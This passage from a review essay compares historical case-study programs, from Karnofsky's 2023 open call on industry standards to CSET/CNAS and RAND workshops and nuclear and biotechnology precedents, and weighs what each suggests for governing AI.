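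The clearest disagreement is about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might make miscalculation less likely. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Neither position follows directly from the nuclear comparison. The atomic race was fast and secret, so it is weak evidence about a fast race in which rivals can see each other's progress.

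The editors present this disagreement in their introduction as a choice policymakers have to make. At the front of the volume, though, they write that the authors "collectively" consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and propose alternatives such as an AI cartel. In their own list of the papers, they attribute the cartel proposal to Vaynman and Volpe alone. Brundage does call for common standards, verification and incentives, but the editors, not Brundage, suggest a cartel as a way to provide them.

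## Short studies of industry standards bought through an open call

In his open call of May 2023, Holden Karnofsky told applicants they didn't need to be experts, as long as they could find out how a standard worked from books, websites or interviews. Microsoft and RAND, by contrast, recruited authors who already knew their subjects. Karnofsky's call brought in many more studies than either of Microsoft's programs, often from people who had only days or weeks to learn the field.

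### Two studies from 2015

Katja Grace, who was not a historian, had already been paid to check famous precedents in 2015, when she wrote two case studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. One was about Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and the other was about the Asilomar conference. People worried about AI sometimes cited both as examples of scientists who foresaw a danger and acted in time, and Grace wanted to know whether those stories were true.

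Szilárd's story turned out to be partly true. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and later had the British government keep the patent secret, but Grace concluded that this neither hid the idea nor interested the military in it. His campaign to stop physicists from publishing worked better. Several withheld results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published a paper in 1939 on the neutrons that fission releases. Governments then began looking into a bomb. Grace thought Szilárd's efforts had probably slowed the German program a little, but the program fell so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

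The episode is a useful warning about voluntary secrecy, because one refusal was enough to end the secrecy. But the study covers only one man's career, and MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted its conclusions. Asilomar is limited as a precedent for AI for a different reason. The biologists of 1975 worried mainly about experiments that laboratories could already do or soon would, so they could test their fears and relax the rules within a few years. People planning for much more powerful AI may not be able to do the same.

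Grace also co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that later published two of the studies from Karnofsky's call.

### What Karnofsky asked for

Karnofsky offered to pay for up to 50 hours' work on each study at $75 an hour or more, which comes to at least $3,750 for the full 50 hours. He expected good studies to be 10 to 50 pages long, with the main points readable in one to three pages. *Green Seal and SCS* (Stewart, 2023), a study of the first American eco-labels, follows this format closely and opens with a short summary and a longer one. Karnofsky also recommended language models as research aids, but warned that one had produced the claim that the standards for the strictest biosafety laboratories trace back to Asilomar. He could find no source for this, and an expert he asked was fairly sure it was false.

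Karnofsky imagined that somebody would publish an AI standard, which might tell companies to test a model for a dangerous ability and hold the model back until they had certain protections. Companies would adopt it for good publicity, or because they expected regulation and wanted it to follow rules they could accept. Backing out would then be embarrassing, the standard would become stricter, and governments might eventually write it into law. Standards usually take a long time to spread, and he hoped that studying old ones would help people "speedrun" the process.

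His questions for the authors covered the whole life of a standard:

- how it began, and whether it came before or after the harm it was meant to prevent
- who writes and revises it, and how much say companies and campaigners have
- who audits companies, how much the auditors get to see, and how anyone knows the audits are good
- what stops companies from gaming it
- which companies comply, why they do, what it costs them, and what happens if they stop
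- whether it works, and whether it influenced later laws

He preferred standards for high-stakes activities, such as work with dangerous pathogens. He also wanted cases where auditing was difficult or even adversarial, because it can take a lot of skill to find out what an AI model can do. He was less interested in checklists than in conditional rules, which require stronger safeguards when there are stronger signs of danger. He asked for studies of failures as well as successes, and suggested one on the credit ratings that misled investors before the 2008 financial crisis.

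Karnofsky had already written one short study, on farm animal welfare, from a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in that field. Standards that mostly codify what farms already do are almost universally adopted, while fewer companies adopt the stricter ones from animal welfare groups. The first version of a standard may matter most, since people who revise it tend to aim for about the same level of participation. Even without audits, a company that falsely claims to comply risks being exposed by a whistleblower or an undercover investigator, and possibly a fraud case.

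Bollard also credited activists with a large part in companies' promises to treat animals better. His program funded many such activists, so he knew the campaigns well but was not neutral about them.

### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he thanked her, among others, for help with the call. Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, four months after the call. The policy has the conditional form he described, requiring the company to have stronger protections if a model has dangerous abilities. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025.

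He therefore had a personal interest in standards that an AI company could accept. The call reflects this to some extent, since he described a compelling standard as one that should not compromise a company's business more than clearly necessary. But a sponsor looking for easy rules would have had little reason to pay for studies of gaming, adversarial audits and failed standards. His interest probably affected the premise that standards which begin as voluntary are a promising route more than it affected what individual authors found.

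### The 40 studies on the public list

The call produced several dozen studies. Karnofsky paid for most of them through the project, while some authors worked unpaid or adapted something they had written for another purpose. In June 2024 he published a list with 40 entries. Moritz von Knebel wrote six of them, on subjects from chemical plants to nuclear inspections. Some entries cover subjects that are standards only in a loose sense, such as CERN, doping controls in boxing, and NASA's precautions against life on the moon.

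Some entries overlap with the other programs. Asterisk's article on nuclear non-proliferation is on the list, and Robert Trager, who led the proposal to certify countries' regulation of civilian AI, co-wrote two of the aviation studies.

When Karnofsky posted the list, he said he had hoped to write up his reflections but was publishing only the links for now. He does not appear to have published the reflections since. The studies addressed common questions, so somebody could have compared the answers across industries, but without a synthesis much of that advantage is wasted. CSET and CNAS also examined standards, but through workshops.

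The table attempts such a comparison for six standards on the list.

| Standard | Who checks compliance | Main defence against gaming | Relation to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Accords on bank capital | National supervisors | Left mostly to each country | No legal force, but national laws adopt them |
| Bank stress tests | Central banks | Secret models and changing scenarios | Regulators built on banks' own methods |
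| US rules on dangerous pathogens | Federal inspectors | Unannounced visits | Binding checklists drawn from an advisory handbook |
| Canadian rules on pathogens | Government inspectors | Compulsory incident reports that carry no penalty | Binding law |
| Payment card security | Often assessors hired by the company | Conflict-of-interest policies and checks on assessors | Mostly private contracts |
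| Insurers' crash tests | A nonprofit funded by insurers | New and changed tests | Voluntary ratings that go beyond federal rules |

### From industry practice to law

Conrad Kunadu spent about six weeks studying the Basel Accords for *Scaling and Sustaining Standards* (2023). The failure of a German bank, Herstatt, in 1974 led central bankers to form the Basel Committee. In the 1980s American officials feared that Japanese banks were making higher profits because they could hold less capital, so the officials pressed for a common rule. The first accord followed in 1988. The committee's charter gives its decisions no legal force, but countries inside and outside the committee have widely implemented its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. Kunadu counts more than 100 jurisdictions that have adopted the accords, though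 not all comply fully.

Kunadu attributes this mainly to years of consultation, helped by earlier bank failures and American power. He is unenthusiastic about starting work on a Basel-style standard for AI without much more agreement on the risks, and he warns against relying on standards to slow AI down. These conclusions are unusually discouraging for a study funded by a supporter of standards, which is some evidence that the funding did not determine them.

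His summary wrongly describes the committee as doing little to ensure compliance once it has published a standard, though. Since 2012 the committee has graded how faithfully its members carry out the accords, and in 2014 it found the European Union materially non-compliant. The EU still kept several of its departures from the standard. An AI body modelled on Basel could therefore probably find out which countries were falling short of the standard, but it would need something stronger than grades to make them comply.

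Nathan Barnard's study of bank stress tests supports Karnofsky's theory more directly. Banks had developed such tests in the early 1990s to judge the risk of mortgages and other loans. After the 2008 crisis, central banks built on the same methods, partly because a working model saved them effort. Barnard concluded that governments might well turn AI companies' own safety practices into law. (Aaron, who interviewed him on a podcast a few weeks later, thought the study deserved more attention than it had received.)

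Events have since supported Barnard's forecast. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing voluntarily. But in banking, voluntary standards had failed to prevent the crisis that made compulsory ones politically possible. Barnard thought good legislation would probably come only after a crisis.

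### Paying the tester

Barnard's most useful material is about tests that firms could anticipate. Before 2008, banks that created complicated mortgage securities paid the rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies also helped design the securities, so a good rating was almost guaranteed. Barnard saw a similar danger in AI companies that pay their own evaluators or train models to pass tests the companies already know.

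A government examiner can have the same problem. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, had to tell them about changes to its stress test. It also never updated a model built on data from 1993. The test's worst scenario had house prices falling by 13 per cent, but they fell by 18 per cent. The companies had passed the test easily, then needed $191 billion from the government.

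The Federal Reserve kept its models secret for this reason, and Barnard recommends that AI evaluators do the same. Secrecy has been hard for a public agency to defend. Banks sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 over the lack of public comment on its models and scenarios, and in October 2025 it proposed to publish the models. Barnard also credits the Federal Reserve's political independence for the success of its tests, while Judge, in Microsoft's chapter on the same subject, gives more weight to the public money behind them.

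A specialist would have caught one of Barnard's errors. He treats the orderly takeover of Credit Suisse in 2023 as mild evidence in favour of Europe's stress tests, and says it required no public bailout. But Credit Suisse was a Swiss bank that the European Central Bank's tests did not cover, and the Swiss government guaranteed up to nine billion francs of the buyer's losses, although the buyer never used the guarantee.

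The payment card industry uses private assessors for its data security standard, PCI DSS, which applies to businesses that handle card details. Large merchants usually hire an approved assessor, who then has a reason to keep the client happy. When the standard was 16 years old, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors v4.0* (2021) added periodic checks on assessing firms' quality control and a requirement that they have a conflict-of-interest policy.

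*Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) reports that only 32.4 per cent of organisations fully complied with the payment card security standard in 2022. It compares the standard with European and American data laws and suggests that weak penalties are part of the reason. A business that misses one of several hundred requirements does not count as fully compliant, so the figure sounds worse than it is. Still, card companies can fine a merchant or stop it from accepting cards, and most AI standards would start with weaker means of enforcement.

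Car insurers, which pay for crashes, provide all the funding for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States and Canada, as its president, Harkey (2025), told Congress. In 1995 the institute began rating cars in crash tests to push carmakers beyond the federal requirements. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, by IIHS researchers Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), tried to estimate how many lives the resulting improvements had saved, and IIHS (2026) put the number at nearly 50,000. The institute was assessing its own program, and carmakers might have made some of the improvements anyway. Still, the funding arrangement is attractive because insurers lose money if an unsafe car gets a good rating.

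Honest funding did not stop carmakers from gaming the tests. In 2012 the institute added a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and some carmakers strengthened only that side. The institute later tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did equally well, and the institute began rating both sides. AI developers can tune a model to a known test much more cheaply than a carmaker can redesign a frame, so evaluators would have to change their tests more often.

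The institute also helped negotiate a 2016 promise by 20 carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new cars. In 2024 the federal regulator issued a rule requiring a more demanding version. This is close to the route Karnofsky had in mind, but it took eight years, even though the technology's success is easy to measure.

### Two readings of a revoked licence

The studies of American and Canadian pathogen rules come closest to what Karnofsky wanted, because both cover dangerous research and compulsory inspection. They also show how hard it is to judge whether such a system works.

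*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the US Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that wants to work with any of the listed pathogens and toxins has to register, pass an inspection and submit its staff to FBI background checks. Federal inspectors carry out the inspections themselves, often unannounced. From 2003 through 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya regard this as evidence that the program had reduced risk.

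rosehadshar (2023), in *A case study of regulation done well?*, argues for the Canadian system partly on opposite grounds. Canada had revoked no licences and brought only one prosecution since its law of 2009, and the study takes this as a sign of very high compliance. Either interpretation could be right. Ten revocations could mean that inspectors caught dangerous laboratories or that laboratories were careless, and no revocations could mean that everyone behaved well or that inspectors were lenient. Licence counts cannot settle the matter without a separate measure of accidents.

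Canadian laboratories must report exposures and missing pathogens, and the regulator does not punish them for reporting. About 5 per cent of licence holders had an exposure in a year, and about 0.5 per cent had an infection, but there are no figures from before the law to compare these with. The regulator's main target is the share of compliance problems that laboratories fix on time, which reached 98 per cent. This does not measure how often the problems occur.

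The Canadian study took about 16 hours, which would have cost $1,200 at the call's minimum rate. It relies heavily on government documents and a conversation with one employee of the regulator. To its credit, it attaches a probability to each main claim, such as 75 per cent for the claim that the system is quite effective compared with others. Each probability is the author's estimated chance of still believing the claim after another 40 hours of work. Microsoft's experts gave readers nothing comparable.

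Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed three former officials with experience of the American program, two of whom also reviewed the report. Anderson-Samways and Acharya admit that some of their lessons for AI are "not supported with reference to evidence from FSAP itself". In those cases, the history provides a model for proposals that people already favoured for other reasons, such as licensing AI research.

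### Standards for dangers nobody can yet measure

Soon after the call appeared, a commenter objected that the most useful cases would come from fields where people did not yet know how to verify safety. Aircraft inspectors know roughly what a safe wing looks like, but nobody knows how to show that a very powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

A member of the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act replied that a standard can still work despite such disagreement. If experts cannot agree on any way to verify a product, the standard can include no way for that product to comply, and a company that must comply cannot sell it. This works only if the law is already binding and governments are willing to accept delays to products. The committee fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the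 rules for high-risk AI until the standards were ready. A company would have even less reason to hold back a product if the standard were voluntary.

By a generous count, fewer than ten of the 40 studies address the objection. The two on pathogens do so because engineered viruses pose risks that experts cannot estimate well. The American program regulates a list of known dangers and largely misses pathogens that nobody has made yet. Canada requires researchers to assess the risks before they work with an agent not in its database. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer the Canadian approach for AI, but they accept that a risk assessment is of little use when the experts are guessing. They suggest that governments might then have to slow or pause development until better methods exist. IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* lists a more systematic companion search for precedents,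 which covered every federal agency and included the analysis of uncertain phenomena among its criteria.

Nuclear power is a more hopeful case, and several studies on the list cover it. Designers of early reactors concentrated on a few severe accidents that a plant had to survive, such as the sudden break of a large pipe. In 1975, eighteen years after the first large American power reactor started up, a government-funded team led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chances of many chains of failure. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than most designers had assumed. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the team's summary in January 1979. That March, a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

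Because engineers knew how often individual valves and pumps failed, Rasmussen's team could estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so evaluators cannot yet apply the method in full.

The moon study on the list fits the objection best. Before Apollo 11, scientists could not rule out lunar microbes, and NASA planned to quarantine the crew for three weeks. It had considered lifting the capsule onto the ship with the astronauts sealed inside, but this was awkward and possibly dangerous for them. Instead, a diver opened the hatch while the capsule floated in the Pacific and threw in the isolation suits.

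## Workshops built around historical cases

The researchers paid to study standards mostly worked alone, and nobody brought them together to compare results. In a workshop, organisers prepare a few cases in advance, and a group discusses what they mean for AI. Participants can correct each other and add experience that a single researcher lacks. But they have only a few hours for each case, and the organisers usually decide afterwards what conclusions to draw from the discussion.

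### Standards from five industries

CSET and the think tank CNAS held five sessions between July and October 2022 on how other industries make standards. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes a working group of people from universities, companies, nonprofits and government bodies, most of whom had worked on AI. The presenters, who supplied the knowledge of each industry, included a banking lawyer, a physician, a former FDA official and a safety manager from the waste industry.

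The participants spent the final session looking for common themes, which Narayanan and colleagues turned into six conclusions and eleven recommendations. They published these in November 2023, a year after the sessions, and tied several of them to an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the month before. Readers therefore can't tell which ideas came from the participants and which Narayanan and colleagues added later.

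| Conclusion | Cases behind it | One of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments should cover how AI systems depend on each other | Banking, cybersecurity | Operators of critical infrastructure should track these dependencies |
| Testing should match the risk, and testers should repeat it as systems change | Medical devices | The Defense Department should set triggers for stricter testing of military AI |
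| Smaller companies need help to comply | Workplace safety | Congress should create a trial AI Compliance Assistance Office |
| Independent bodies can make standards easier to write, obtain and check | Workplace safety, green buildings | The government should order a study of who should accredit certifiers |
| Some governance can work without regulation | Green buildings, cybersecurity, banking | The G7 should discuss an equivalent for AI of FATF, the body that sets rules against money laundering |
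| Standard-setters should coordinate and check whether standards work | Workplace safety, green buildings, cybersecurity | The US standards institute, NIST, should support testbeds for AI standards |

The conclusion about testing has the firmest basis, because the medical case shows how the harm happens. The FDA reserves its strictest tests for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers. The maker of a less risky device can often avoid full testing by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If each version only has to resemble an earlier one, many small changes can add up to a device that nobody has properly tested. Specialists call this predicate creep. One metal hip implant reached American patients without clinical trials because it resembled earlier implants, and its maker recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation.

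Narayanan and colleagues point out that AI developers also change their models gradually, and that they understand the effects of a change less well than device makers do. The cause of the problem is therefore present in both fields and is probably stronger in AI. The case is less useful for deciding how much change should trigger a new test, a question Narayanan and colleagues leave to further research.

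The banking case offers a way to measure dependence. The Basel Committee scores large banks on size, cross-border activity, complexity, links to other banks and how easily others could replace them, and the highest-scoring banks have to hold more capital. Narayanan and colleagues suggest similar indicators for AI in critical infrastructure, such as whether a substitute is available. The idea is sensible, but such scores can miss risks. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of globally important banks when it failed in March 2023, yet American officials judged the danger to the financial system serious enough to protect all the bank's depositors.

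The evidence on help with compliance is thinner. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, funds free advice for small businesses and generally suspends inspections while the advisers are at work. Its outreach staff held more than 6,200 activities in the 2022 fiscal year and reached 2.7 million people, but these figures do not show whether anyone became safer. Advisers can also refer an employer who refuses to fix a serious hazard to the enforcement staff. Narayanan and colleagues propose opening an AI office before Congress has passed any AI rules, and such an office could not threaten enforcement in this way.

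The main example of a private body that works quickly is the nonprofit U.S. Green Building Council. Its LEED standard awards buildings points for features such as low water use. The main versions of LEED since 2009 have come out four to six years apart, while OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. But Narayanan and colleagues call the four years between two versions of NIST's cybersecurity framework too slow for AI.

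Narayanan and colleagues also cite research that LEED buildings caused 50 per cent less greenhouse gas from water use than ordinary buildings, 48 per cent less from solid waste and 5 per cent less from transport. These figures exclude emissions from heating, cooling and lighting. They acknowledge that other researchers have found a weaker link between LEED and environmental results, and that commercial incentives and public pressure make LEED's effect hard to isolate.

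FATF is a stronger example of pressure without regulation, since 72 of the 98 countries it had listed reformed enough to come off its lists. But shame is only part of the pressure, because members apply extra checks to dealings with blacklisted countries and sometimes take countermeasures. The proposed AI lists would include companies, but FATF lists only countries, so the case provides no evidence about how companies would respond.

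The call to check whether standards are effective draws on three of the five cases, but none of them shows that regular summits or testbeds would solve the problem. NIST has since taken up the same question. In a report for the institute, Julia Lane noted that people often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure their adoption or effects, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

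### A day of backcasting at RAND

RAND and the Long Run Institute held a workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024 to find out whether history could improve backcasting. In backcasting, participants start from a desirable future, imagine that they live in it, and describe the steps that led there from the present. They consider what people want and how they could get it, rather than what is likely to happen, as they would in forecasting. Starting from one fixed future also leaves fewer possible paths to consider.

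The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Lempert and colleagues divided them into two groups and gave each a scenario for 2045:

- **Rising Choir** describes a decentralised world in which an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them govern themselves directly. Each person has two humanoid robots on average, and the world economy is twenty times larger.
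- **The Singularis** describes people with AI enhancements living in harmony with people who have none. Everyone works ten hours a week and receives a basic income.

Each group had an hour to plan a best-selling book of 2045 about how AI had made this good life possible. A journalist then interviewed the groups' spokespeople as if they had written the books. Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases, and the groups then spent another hour revising their stories.

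The morning groups spent much of their time objecting to the scenarios. The Rising Choir group, for example, doubted that AI would expand the economy twentyfold between 2024 and 2045. That doubt was reasonable, since such an expansion would require growth of about 15 per cent a year.

### The three cases

The case on labour-displacing machines starts with the recent shift to a knowledge economy, in which American wages stopped keeping pace with productivity by the 1980s. It then presents the British Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Real wages there took roughly 70 years from the 1770s to catch up with productivity, and handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. It also includes newer research in which wages recovered sooner, so readers learn that historians disagree about the length of the delay.

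The electricity case concerns a different delay. Thomas Edison began distributing electric power in 1882, but the large gains in American productivity arrived about 40 years later, after factories had reorganised around electric motors. The case also describes how investors in new technologies have repeatedly created bubbles, as they did with railways in the 1840s and bicycles in the 1890s.

The monopoly case had the clearest influence on the policy discussion. It covers roughly 1880 to 1920, when companies brought electricity, telephones and street railways to North American cities. Small competing firms could still earn good profits in limited areas, so technology did not make monopoly inevitable. Some companies won their monopolies through politics. In 1901 the new Montreal Light, Heat and Power Company gained the power to set prices and to use the streets without the city's consent. W.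 D. Lighthall, the mayor of a nearby suburb, called on other towns to resist.

Governments responded with antitrust laws, regulatory commissions and sometimes public ownership. Some private utilities asked for regulation because they feared cities would otherwise take them over.

After hearing this history, many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power in a similar way. They worried that whole industries would depend on a few suppliers of cloud computing or data storage, and that traditional antitrust measures might not keep up. Some suggested that governments might eventually treat AI services as essential utilities, with rules to keep them affordable, reliable and open to all customers.

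The comparison fits data centers better than AI models. A second electricity company had to lay its own wires under the same streets, while a customer can switch to another AI model fairly easily. If some power companies welcomed regulation as protection, large AI companies might also welcome utility status because it would keep out competitors. Participants raised this worry about licences for AI, but the proceedings record no similar discussion of utilities.

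One chart in the case also needed more checking. It relates food adulteration to consumer confidence before and after the US food and drug law of 1906. Regular surveys of consumer confidence began only in the 1940s, so the chart's confidence figures can't be direct measurements. With three cases to hear over lunch, the participants had little chance to notice the problem.

The other cases had less visible influence. The electricity case probably prompted the participants' concern that AI research depends too much on private investors, who may leave when a bubble bursts. The wage case led to general warnings about inequality but no comparable proposal. International cooperation, one of the two main policy themes that Lempert and colleagues took from the workshop, is not the main subject of any of the three cases.

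### Whether the history made a difference

Lempert and colleagues thought the cases had helped, because the afternoon discussions were broader. Participants moved from criticising the scenarios to asking whether twentieth-century institutions would need rebuilding.

The organisers also acknowledged the pilot's limits. Most participants already had a connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute, often through an advisory board. The organisers supplied the scenarios because the group had no time to write its own, and they suggested that a future workshop might last two days so that participants could write them. They did not formally evaluate the cases' influence and had no comparison group.

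The participants had also received the cases, about 30 pages, before they arrived, so the morning was not a clean example of backcasting without history. By the afternoon, the groups had already raised many of their objections to the scenarios, and the organisers had asked them to draw on the cases.

A scenario can broaden a discussion in this way. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a workshop where participants considered a future in which AI could replace every job by 2030. They arrived thinking about unemployment insurance and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for.

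Workshops are still good for finding out which cases officials can use and which ideas those cases suggest to them. At the RAND workshop, monopolies led to more specific proposals than weavers' wages did, which could help an author writing for officials choose cases. Vermeer chose his cases largely because people already cited them, and he had no such evidence about how officials would use them.

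A group's agreement does not show that a lesson is true. Some RAND participants said that regulation had killed innovation in railroads, while others blamed unions, and an afternoon's conversation could not settle who was right. The Rising Choir group also concluded that AI would be less transformative than some people expect. The organisers had told participants to leave out existential risks, and all three cases were about technologies that changed economies over decades, so both the instructions and the choice of cases favoured that conclusion.

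### A test with and without the cases

Lempert and colleagues suggest comparing workshops in which some participants receive historical cases and others do not. A simple version would assign people to groups at random and give every group the same scenario and amount of time. Half the groups would read the historical cases, and the rest would read an equally long text about AI without any history. Judges who did not know which groups had read the cases would then rate the range and practicality of the policies each group proposed.

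Such a test would need many groups. People who talk together influence each other, so the RAND workshop provides two observations of group discussion rather than 12. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe divided 227 people into groups, with 11 groups for each of four methods, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy. With 11 groups per method, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two methods only if the difference is at least about one and a quarter standard deviations, which is very large. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the test would need about 64 groups per method. A first trial could use students or junior officials, since few organisers could recruit enough former members of Congress.

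Testing whether history improves people's judgment requires questions with known answers. Forecasting researchers have some evidence that history can help. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time. When experts listed similar past situations and an administrator derived forecasts from them, 46 per cent of the forecasts were right. Having experts work together did not improve accuracy.

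In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) got a different result for groups. They asked experts to predict the results of two government programs, one that subsidised students' laptops and one that trained parents in internet safety. Experts who recalled analogies on their own were 8.4 per cent more accurate on average than experts without help, while a group that discussed its analogies was 54.4 per cent more accurate. But the larger figure comes from a single group of five people, so it may depend heavily on who they were.

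In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami described a real space mission without naming it, so that participants could not remember how it had turned out. The organisers of an AI workshop could do the same with a little-known technology policy from another country, and score each group's predictions against what happened. They should give some groups a historical case that they know is a poor match for that policy. If those groups follow it as readily as other groups follow a good match, officials probably need more help choosing cases than discussing them.

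## Why the same technologies yielded different lessons

Several of these studies cover the same few technologies but often give different advice. Allen and Chan, for instance, graded the American government's management of catastrophic nuclear risk a partial failure, while Vermeer lists the absence of nuclear war since 1945 among the "unequivocal successes" of nuclear governance.

Two institutes have studied the FDA, which Microsoft's experts also covered. *Safe before sale* (2023) is by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up to study data and AI. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* is by the AI Now Institute, an American policy institute critical of the largest technology companies.

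The table shows the main cases in six fields. The open call produced too many studies to list, so its row gives examples.

| Program | Nuclear | Biology | Aviation | Computing | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2015 | Szilárd's secrecy campaign | Asilomar | – | – | – | – |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Weapons | Weapons and biotechnology | Military aircraft | Cyber technology | – | – |
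| CSET, 2021 | – | – | Stealth aircraft | – | – | – |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, 2021–22 | The bomb and the Baruch Plan | – | – | – | – | – |
| Open call, 2023 | Reactors, non-proliferation | Pathogen laboratories | Aviation standards | Payment card security | Bank capital, stress tests | – |
| CSET and CNAS, 2023 | – | – | – | Cybersecurity | Banking | Medical devices |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | High-risk medical devices |
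| Microsoft, 2024 | IAEA | – | ICAO | – | International financial bodies | – |
| AI Now Institute, 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | Drugs |
| Vermeer, 2024 | Weapons and power | Genetic engineering | – | Internet, encryption | – | – |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | IAEA, START | Biological Weapons Convention | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Power | Genome editing | Aircraft testing | Cybersecurity | Stress tests | Drugs, medical devices |
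| RAND and Perry World House, 2025 | Deterrence, arms control | – | – | – | – | – |

Nine of the 13 programs used nuclear history. Far fewer used false alarms, though an official who suspects that people exaggerate the dangers of AI would learn most from those cases. The nearest examples are Asilomar and NASA's quarantine for lunar microbes, where the danger turned out to be smaller than some scientists had feared. The programs included almost no technologies that had disappointed.

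Social media is missing from the table too, although it is a recent case of companies giving software to billions of people before governments had set rules. Few of the studies examine how China governed a technology, though an international agreement on AI would need China's participation.

### Three measures of nuclear success

Allen and Chan looked at how the United States ran its own nuclear arsenal, and faulted the government for accidents and for neglecting safety upgrades. Weapons engineers had been asking for better protection on older bombs since the 1970s, but it was 1990 before the Defense Department, worried about what a fire might do to the warhead, took one type of nuclear missile off its alert bombers.

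Vermeer looks mainly at what happened between states, such as whether anyone used a nuclear weapon in war and how many countries acquired one. He counts something as a governance failure only if its outcome is broadly considered adverse, which excludes near misses such as the 1961 accident over North Carolina, in which neither bomb exploded. Such accidents make up much of Allen and Chan's evidence.

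Zaidi and Dafoe instead examine how close rival governments came to putting the technology under joint control. They find that from 1944 to 1951 the governments discussed it seriously but failed to achieve it. This is compatible with Vermeer's record of slow proliferation, because the institutions that slowed it mostly came later.

The lesson drawn from a case can depend heavily on the year the study ends. Four countries besides the United States tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964, or about one every five years after 1945. Five more acquired one in the next 60 years, or one every 12 years. An analyst who stopped in 1964 would probably have called non-proliferation a failure, while one writing in 2024 could reasonably call it a success.

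These findings don't contradict each other. The United States could handle its weapons carelessly, fail to agree with Moscow on international control, and still avoid a nuclear war. An official who cites "the nuclear case" as a precedent for AI therefore has to say which problem it is for, since otherwise it could be used to support almost any policy. The accident record is relevant to how a company or an army handles its own models, and the spread of the bomb is relevant to who else gets them.

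### Where biotechnology begins and ends

Allen and Chan's biotech case includes biological weapons. They stress that peaceful and military work share much of their equipment and many skills, which makes biotechnology a clear example of dual use. Vermeer enters "no" for dual use in his table. His case covers the experiments discussed at Asilomar and the later editing of human embryos, but deliberately leaves out synthetic biology and its applications, including weapons.

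In a note under his table, Vermeer says that the entries for genetic engineering describe policy at the time of Asilomar, and that later changes in the technology and its threats make the lessons "quite nuanced". The entries describe that policy fairly, since the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. But the technology already had military uses. The Soviet Union started its Biopreparat program in 1973, two years before the conference, and its scientists went on to engineer germs that resisted antibiotics. Vermeer's text also calls human embryo editing "not dual-use", which the note does not cover because that technique arrived about four decades after Asilomar.

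He justifies leaving weapons out by citing the international norm against developing and using them. This is awkward in a study of governance, because governance produced that norm. Excluding weapons because they are banned makes the rest of the case look peaceful and omits the worst known violation of the ban.

The lesson drawn from biotechnology depends on what the case study counts as biotechnology. A study limited to the experiments of the 1970s describes a small community of scientists who agreed on precautions at Asilomar. Allen and Chan, who include weapons, describe a powerful state that gave up a weapon because poorer rivals could make it cheaply. The open-call studies of pathogen laboratories deal mostly with licences and inspectors, and Microsoft's experts on genome editing write about regulating each use separately. All four accounts can be accurate, but an AI company that wanted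 to avoid inspections would prefer the one about Asilomar.

Vermeer suggests the genetic engineering model for AI that is dangerous but easy to develop. Changing genetic engineering's dual-use entry to "yes" in his table would make it resemble that kind of AI more closely. But his history would then have to include Biopreparat, where scientists' shared norms restrained nobody, and the model would look much less attractive.

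### Three studies of the FDA

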